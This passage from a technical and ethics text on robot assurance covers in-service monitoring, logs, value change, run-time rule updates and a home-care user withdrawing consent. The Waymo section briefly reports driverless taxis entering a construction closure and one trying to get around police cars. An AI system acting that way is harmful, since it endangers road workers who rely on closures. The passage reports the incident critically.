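A team could still use most of these outputs in a PRAISE case. The register from IEEE 7000 could support claims about why the robot has its rules, and the risk records from BS 8611 or Article 9 would go into the risk matrix. An honest fundamental rights assessment would help with autonomy and the list of affected groups. The team would have to find its own evidence about benefits and about who should receive compensation, because none of these documents clearly requires such evidence.

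## Observation in service: monitoring, incidents and changing rules

An assurance case covers a particular robot, user and setting, and any of these can change once the robot is in service. A second person may move into the flat, the manufacturer may update the speech recogniser, or the user may come to dislike something they had agreed to. The evidence gathered before deployment may then no longer apply.

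### How an assurance lapses

Different changes undermine different evidence. If a new user speaks less clearly than the previous one, someone has to repeat the tests of whether the robot recognises a refusal. After a software update, the team's proof may apply to a design the robot no longer uses. If the robot moves from a flat to a care home, more people can object to what it does, and nobody has consulted them. A rule that everyone had approved can become illegal under a new law.

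Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, trace part of the difficulty to engineering standards, most of which assume that engineers can define a system's requirements precisely and completely before it operates. That assumption fails for systems that adapt in use, so Chance and colleagues want certification to continue at run time. According to *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), it is still an open challenge for developers to show that a robot meets its norms at first deployment and continues to meet them as its situation changes.

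A change in values is harder to notice than an update or a new tenant, because the robot and the flat may look the same as before. *Design for value change* (Ibo van de Poel, 2018) proposed a taxonomy of such changes, and *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes five kinds. The last column of the table gives invented examples for the ALMI home-care robot.

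| Kind of change | Example from Van Der Weij and colleagues | Possible example for the ALMI robot |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | People begin to value time away from machines, which nobody had listed as a principle |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Noise from wind turbines turned out to affect neighbours' health | The robot's motors keep the person downstairs awake |
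| Priorities change | Car designers gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists | After a widely reported death, families put safety further ahead of privacy |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy once mostly meant a room of one's own and now often means control over data | A user objects to having the robot in the bedroom even with its camera off |
| The specification changes | EU law banned battery cages, so animal welfare required different housing | New guidance says that help should be on its way two minutes after a fall |

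A change in the meaning of a value such as privacy is probably the easiest to miss, because the team's records would still list "privacy" and every check of the data protection rules would still pass. Van Der Weij and colleagues mention Google Glass, camera-equipped glasses that people found intrusive even when they were not recording.

They recommend watching for such changes throughout a technology's life. One tool, ValueMonitor, traces values in large collections of text, even where the text does not name them. International surveys such as the World Values Survey track what people say matters to them. These methods might reveal a shift across a society, but they would not show that one woman has begun to dread the robot's morning visit.

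A change in what people accept is also not necessarily an improvement. Steinert and Coggins list seven problems with robots that follow norms, including outdated norms, paternalism and the possibility that the technology alters the norms. Residents of a care home might stop shutting the bathroom door because the robot keeps opening it. If hardly anyone surveyed a year later minded, and the team relaxed its privacy rule for that reason, it would be justifying the change with an attitude the robot had produced.

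### Logs, black boxes and complaints

The simplest record is a log of what the robot detected and did. The enforcement layer in SLEEC@run.time keeps one for an administrator to inspect. A log can show that the robot called for help three minutes and ten seconds after it detected a fall, which is good evidence of whether it met a deadline. But it cannot include a fall the robot did not detect. If the log lists 38 falls with a prompt call after each, it looks perfect even if the user fell 45 times. To find missed falls, someone has to compare the log with accounts from the user, the carers and the hospital.

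In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. They argued that nobody could properly establish responsibility without such a recorder, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots that lacked one.

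Suppose a carer finds the ALMI user unconscious on the floor and no ambulance has come. The robot may have missed the fall, mistaken a groan for a refusal, followed a badly written rule, or placed a call that never connected. These failures look the same to the carer but need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the time of each detection, the robot's estimate of whether the user was responsive, the rule it applied and the result of the call. If the operator can change rules during operation, the recorder must also store which version was in force.

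Such a recorder would be far more intrusive in a home than in a cockpit. It could store only the robot's conclusions, such as "user responded", and discard the sound and video. That would protect the user's privacy, but investigators could not check whether the user had responded. A reasonable compromise might be to keep raw recordings for a few hours and preserve them only after an incident, with the user's prior agreement. But if the user first mentioned a humiliation a week later, the recording of it would already have been deleted.

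Complaints can reveal problems that are not flagged in the log because no rule covers them. They also bear directly on the main claim in PRAISE, since a complaint may be a reasonable objection that the team failed to foresee. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because some users can't remember what happened and others may fear that the operator will take the robot away. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. If the manufacturer added a button for "I didn't like that", complaints might rise tenfold without any change in the robot's behaviour.

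Formal inquiries go further than any of these records because they examine the organisation. Cullen criticised safety management on Piper Alpha, and Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe. No sensor measures either problem. But inquiries usually follow deaths, and a robot leaving someone undressed in front of a visitor would rarely prompt one.

All these records also need a standard to be judged against. Software testers call the source of the right answer an *oracle*. Chance and colleagues describe how to design suitable oracles for run-time checks as an unresolved problem. The rule itself can be the oracle for whether a robot met a deadline, but the best available oracle for whether it treated someone with respect is often the person concerned.

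### How patients talk to Dora

Researchers can sometimes learn how people regard a machine without asking them. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) examines telephone calls with Dora, Ufonia's voice assistant, after cataract surgery. It uses conversation analysis, which involves reading each reply as evidence of how the speaker understood what came before. The calls came from clinical trials and user testing, so some speakers were testers rather than patients.

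Hazel and colleagues compared replies to Dora's opening question about how the person was. They print 17 excerpts, ten from earlier versions of Dora and seven from later ones:

| | Earlier versions | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical replies | "good"; "i'm okay" | "not too bad at all. thank you"; "thank you for asking" |
| Intonation at the end | Falling or level | Mostly rising |
| Pause before the answer, where shown | 0.5 to 1.8 seconds | 1.2 to 1.7 seconds |
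| Dora's wording, where shown | "feeling" in eight, "doing" in two | "doing" in all three |

One person who spoke to a later version asked Dora "how are you". Hazel and colleagues conclude that people treated the earlier versions as devices for collecting information and the later ones more like conversation partners. They claim only that patients' replies leave room for them to experience the call as empathetic, not that Dora has empathy.

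They also make no claim about the cause. Ufonia had changed the voice, the response time, the underlying language model and its instructions at the same time. The excerpts suggest that the wording of the question may also have had an influence, because "how are you doing" is more sociable than "how are you feeling" in a call about an operation. One of the two early patients who heard "doing" also said thank you. Hazel and colleagues cite pauses as a sign of the earlier patients' detachment, but the pauses are no shorter in the later excerpts that show them.

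The paper presents excerpts chosen as typical, which is normal in conversation analysis. It does not give the number of calls or how often each kind of reply occurred, so readers can't tell how typical the excerpts are. Four of its six authors work for Ufonia. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that some people answered later versions of Dora much as they would answer a person.

Even this modest claim affects the ethics case for Dora. The workshops on Dora had identified some pressure on patients to change how they speak, and the later calls suggest that this pressure may have eased. One person answered "okay. apart from dry eyes", which gives a clinician more information than "good". But the workshops had also concluded that Dora doesn't deceive patients, and a more natural voice could make that harder to defend. Someone who asks Dora how it is may simply be polite, or may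 have forgotten that it is a machine. The team can't tell which from the transcripts, so it would have to ask patients. An update that seems purely beneficial can therefore reopen a claim that the team had considered settled.

The setting was also unusually safe because every patient in the trial still had an appointment with a clinician. Hazel and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to calls about cancer or mental illness.

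### Waymo's crash figures and the freeway ban

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis up to June 2026 and found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred the taxis from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while continuing to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

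These facts are compatible because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes. An average over millions of ordinary miles is also weak evidence about how the cars behave at a roadblock.

In a PRAISE case for a robo-taxi service, the crash figures would be strong evidence for one part of the non-maleficence argument, that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers would over the same miles. The freeway incident bears on a different part of the case, Porter and colleagues' requirement that people can stop or avoid a malfunctioning car. Road workers rely on a closure to keep traffic away from them, so a car that tries to drive around the police undercuts the claim that they can avoid it, even if nobody is hurt.

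Neither finding shows whether the service distributes its risks fairly. Suppose human drivers would have injured 1,000 people, including 20 wheelchair users, and the driverless cars injured 180, including 30 wheelchair users. Injuries would have fallen by 82% overall but risen by half among wheelchair users. The crash rate also does not show whether pedestrians mind the cameras, whether taxi drivers receive compensation, or whether improving the bus service would have been better.

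California's response is a useful model because it was partial. Regulators barred the cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. An operator could restrict a home-care robot in a similar way, for example by switching off its help with cooking while it continues to watch for falls. Such a restriction matters most when no repair is ready. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

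### Changing the rules of a working robot

When observation shows that a rule is wrong, someone has to change it, preferably without taking the robot out of service. In SLEEC@run.time, experts revise the rules, software translates them into a new rule model, and an uploader sends the model to the server that evaluates it. De Sanctis and colleagues designed the server so that the rest of the enforcement layer can keep running during the update.

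This is enough only if the new rules use conditions and actions that the layer already handles. For example, if stakeholders add an exception for crying patients, a programmer also has to make the monitor recognise crying.

De Sanctis and colleagues call the rules easy to modify, but they did not measure rule changes during operation. They loaded each rule model before running its batch of cases. A live change would probably be quick, since even the slowest responses with the rehabilitation robot's rules took less than a third of a second. Most of these slow responses came just after start-up.

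A bigger worry than speed is what happens to a duty already in progress when the rules change. One of the rehabilitation robot's rules gives it five minutes to wake a patient gently for a meal before it must alert a nurse. If someone uploads new rules after three minutes, the robot might lose track of the deadline, start the five minutes again or alert a nurse under a rule that no longer exists. De Sanctis and colleagues do not specify which should happen. A useful experiment would be to replace rules at random moments during a simulated day and count the duties the robot drops, repeats or carries out wrongly.

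*Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents* (2025), by Partis, Calinescu and others, concerns a robot's workflow, the series of tasks it carries out to reach a goal. Calinescu and colleagues cite it in arguing that agents should update their behaviour when they encounter new norms during operation, as people do when they visit an unfamiliar household. Suppose the ALMI robot learns that its user prays at noon. A guardrail could block the lunch reminder at that time, but the robot might already have brought the pasta. If it adapted its workflow, it could plan lunch for half past twelve. This might also avoid the problem the Pac-Man player had when its supervisor kept blocking its preferred move.

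Calinescu and colleagues point out that the robot must perceive such signals before it can respond to them, and must keep its formal guarantees while it adapts.

*Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the decision to the user. Its software compares people's stated values with their behaviour, points out mismatches and suggests alternatives. In the food-shopping prototype, a user might rate the importance of organic food on a ten-point scale and set a limit of 1,500 miles on how far food may travel. If the user then buys something from further away, the software reports the conflict and recommends other products. The user can change their shopping, change their stated values or ignore the advice.

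Similarly, if a user has told a care robot that privacy matters a great deal but always leaves the curtains open, the robot could mention this and ask whether to change its settings. Asking is better than silently inferring a new preference, because the user may have another reason for leaving the curtains open, such as no longer being able to reach them. Bennaceur and colleagues describe the shopping tool as a proof of concept, and shoppers can ignore a recommendation more easily than a frail person can ignore a robot that keeps asking.

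### Keeping the assurance case up to date

If the robot can change during operation, its assurance case has to change too. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed using operational data to update safety arguments. ENTRUST, a method that Radu Calinescu, Danny Weyns and others published in 2018, automates part of this for software that reconfigures itself.

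Before deployment, ENTRUST's users write as much of the assurance case as they can and leave gaps for evidence that depends on later conditions. When those conditions change, the software searches for a configuration that still meets the requirements, verifies a model of it and fills the gaps with the result. Its developers demonstrated this on an underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system. If one of the vehicle's sensors slows down, the software works out which sensors to use and how fast the vehicle should travel, then adds evidence about the new configuration to the case.

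This works well for numerical requirements, such as a limit on energy use. An ethics case has some of these, but even they need careful handling. Suppose the ALMI case includes the claim that the robot detects at least 95% of falls, and carers confirm that it detected 18 of the last 20, or 90%. A detector with a true rate of 95% would still miss two or more falls out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so software that automatically withdrew the claim would raise many false alarms. It would be better to mark the claim as doubtful and have someone investigate, and to require stronger evidence before suspending the function.

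Live data is less useful for assessing the claim that nobody could reasonably object, because software can count refusals and complaints, but a person has to judge whether an objection is reasonable. A dynamic ethics case should therefore specify who receives each warning, how quickly they must respond and what the robot may do in the meantime. Otherwise, the case could be kept up to date without anyone acting on its warnings.

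### When the user withdraws consent

Suppose the ALMI user has twice fainted and woken to find an ambulance crew in the kitchen. The user then withdraws consent to emergency calls after a fall, unless they agree to one at the time. Updating the guardrail may well be quick, but much of the robot's assurance evidence must also change.

The revised fall rule, R3', already respects a conscious user's refusal for one minute. The main new case is a user who can't answer. The revision was meant to ensure that the robot would call for help then, and this user wants the opposite. With a new measure, `standingConsent`, the exception to the rule could become:

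`unless ((not humanAssents) and (userResponsive or (not standingConsent))) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute`

This rule has a single "unless", so it means the same under both readings of multiple defeaters. But the ban still ends after a minute, after which the rule does not prevent a call. Extending the ban to an hour would create two new faults. If a smoke alarm sounded in the first 58 minutes after a fall, the robot could not obey both this rule and R2, which requires a call within two minutes of an alarm. And because the robot reads the measures only when the rule starts, a user who came round after five minutes and asked for an ambulance would have to wait another 55 minutes.

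The team would do better to re-examine the robot's capabilities. If the robot made separate calls about fires and medical emergencies, a ban on medical calls could not block a fire call. A checkpoint in the telephone software could look up the user's current wishes just before each medical call, so that a change of mind took effect at once. The robot could also alert a neighbour, if the user and the neighbour both agreed.

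| Part of the assurance | What the team has to do | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Add a consent record, separate calls, the checkpoint and the message to the neighbour | The user and the neighbour, after engineers explain what is possible |
| Rules | Replace R3', limit R2 to fire calls, add a rule for alerting the neighbour and leave R1, the meal reminder, unchanged | The user, with independent support; a clinician and a lawyer should advise |
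| Well-formedness proof | Check the whole set again, adding "a user who asks for help gets it" to the wanted behaviour | The people who wrote the rules |
| Design proof | Add the checkpoint to the model and verify every rule again, including R1, because the design has changed | A verification engineer who did not design the change |
| Tests | Work out new expected responses, test speech recognition with faint voices and check that the robot doesn't get stuck when it can't call | The safety engineer |
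| Ethics case | Revise the claims about harm, autonomy and justice, and record remaining doubts | The operator and an independent reviewer |

The decision about medical calls belongs mainly to the user, but somebody should check that they understand it, because the robot is meant for people with mild cognitive impairments and the choice could lead to the user's death. An independent adviser should also ask whether anyone has pressured them, since an operator who pays for false alarms would benefit from fewer calls. If the user understands the risk and has decided freely, a clinician who disagrees should talk to them again but not overrule them.

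The user can't give up fire calls in the same way, because the people upstairs also depend on them. In PRAISE terms, the neighbour now bears a burden, perhaps a frightening one, and may get nothing in return. A case that recorded only the user's gain in autonomy would leave out this burden.

The user's withdrawal takes effect immediately, but the checks may take days. In the meantime, if the robot keeps using R3', it may call an ambulance against the user's express wishes, and if a developer hurriedly edits the guardrail, it may fail to call when the user begs for help. The operator could temporarily switch off automatic medical calls, give the user a simple alarm button and arrange for someone to look in. These measures are inconvenient, but they do not depend on unchecked software.

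### Adapting to one person and keeping the proofs

Most users will eventually want something changed, and repeating all this work each time would make personal settings impractical. The two papers on SLEEC@run.time seem to differ on whether rules should follow individual wishes. In the shorter one, De Sanctis and colleagues say that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised norms and do not encode individual preferences. In the longer one, they say that experts can update the rules to suit individual users' values and preferences.

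Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, favour letting a system adapt within limits set by law, regulation and safety, which it may never cross. Within those limits, the system would learn people's preferences while running and negotiate between them when they conflict. Designers would specify how the system acquires, updates and enforces preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. The paper's example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance data quality, the privacy of people nearby and disturbance to wildlife.

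The proposal is a research agenda, and Autili and colleagues acknowledge that negotiation raises new assurance problems. A proof that the drone stays inside the envelope would not show that it negotiated a fair outcome there. The outcome might favour whoever states their preferences most forcefully, and the wildlife can't state any. The position of the boundary also matters, because if a team treated consent as negotiable, as the engineers of the body-sensor network did, the system could give away something a user had never agreed to trade.

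Changes in user preferences conflict less with proof when designers can foresee them. If the ALMI team had included `standingConsent` in the rules from the start, it could have verified the design for both values before deployment. The user's withdrawal of consent would then have changed a setting, and the existing proof would have covered the result. Ten yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 combinations, and a model checker can cover them all by leaving each preference's value unspecified in the model. The larger model takes longer to check, and people still have to consider whether each combination is acceptable.

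Van Der Weij and colleagues' design strategies help with changes that nobody foresees. Designers can make a technology adaptable, for example with separate guardrails, or let people use it in several ways, as a manual thermostat does. They can also aim for *value robustness*, meaning that a design stays good enough if people later rank or interpret their values differently. To find one, Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the design with the best average score across several sets of values.

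Choosing a care robot's design by its average score is risky. Suppose one design scores 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 under three sets of values, and another scores 6 under each. The first has the higher average, 6.7 against 6, but it would be very bad for anyone who held the third set. A team that wants the robot to be good enough for everyone should set a minimum score instead, which here would favour the second design.

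A sensible policy would let users switch immediately among settings the team has already checked, and would send any other change through the full process. Users should still be able to immediately stop the robot from doing something to them, even if the team has not checked that change, because a proof that the robot obeys its rules does not justify imposing them on someone who has withdrawn consent. Permission for the robot to do something new, such as giving medication without asking, can wait until the team has finished its checks.
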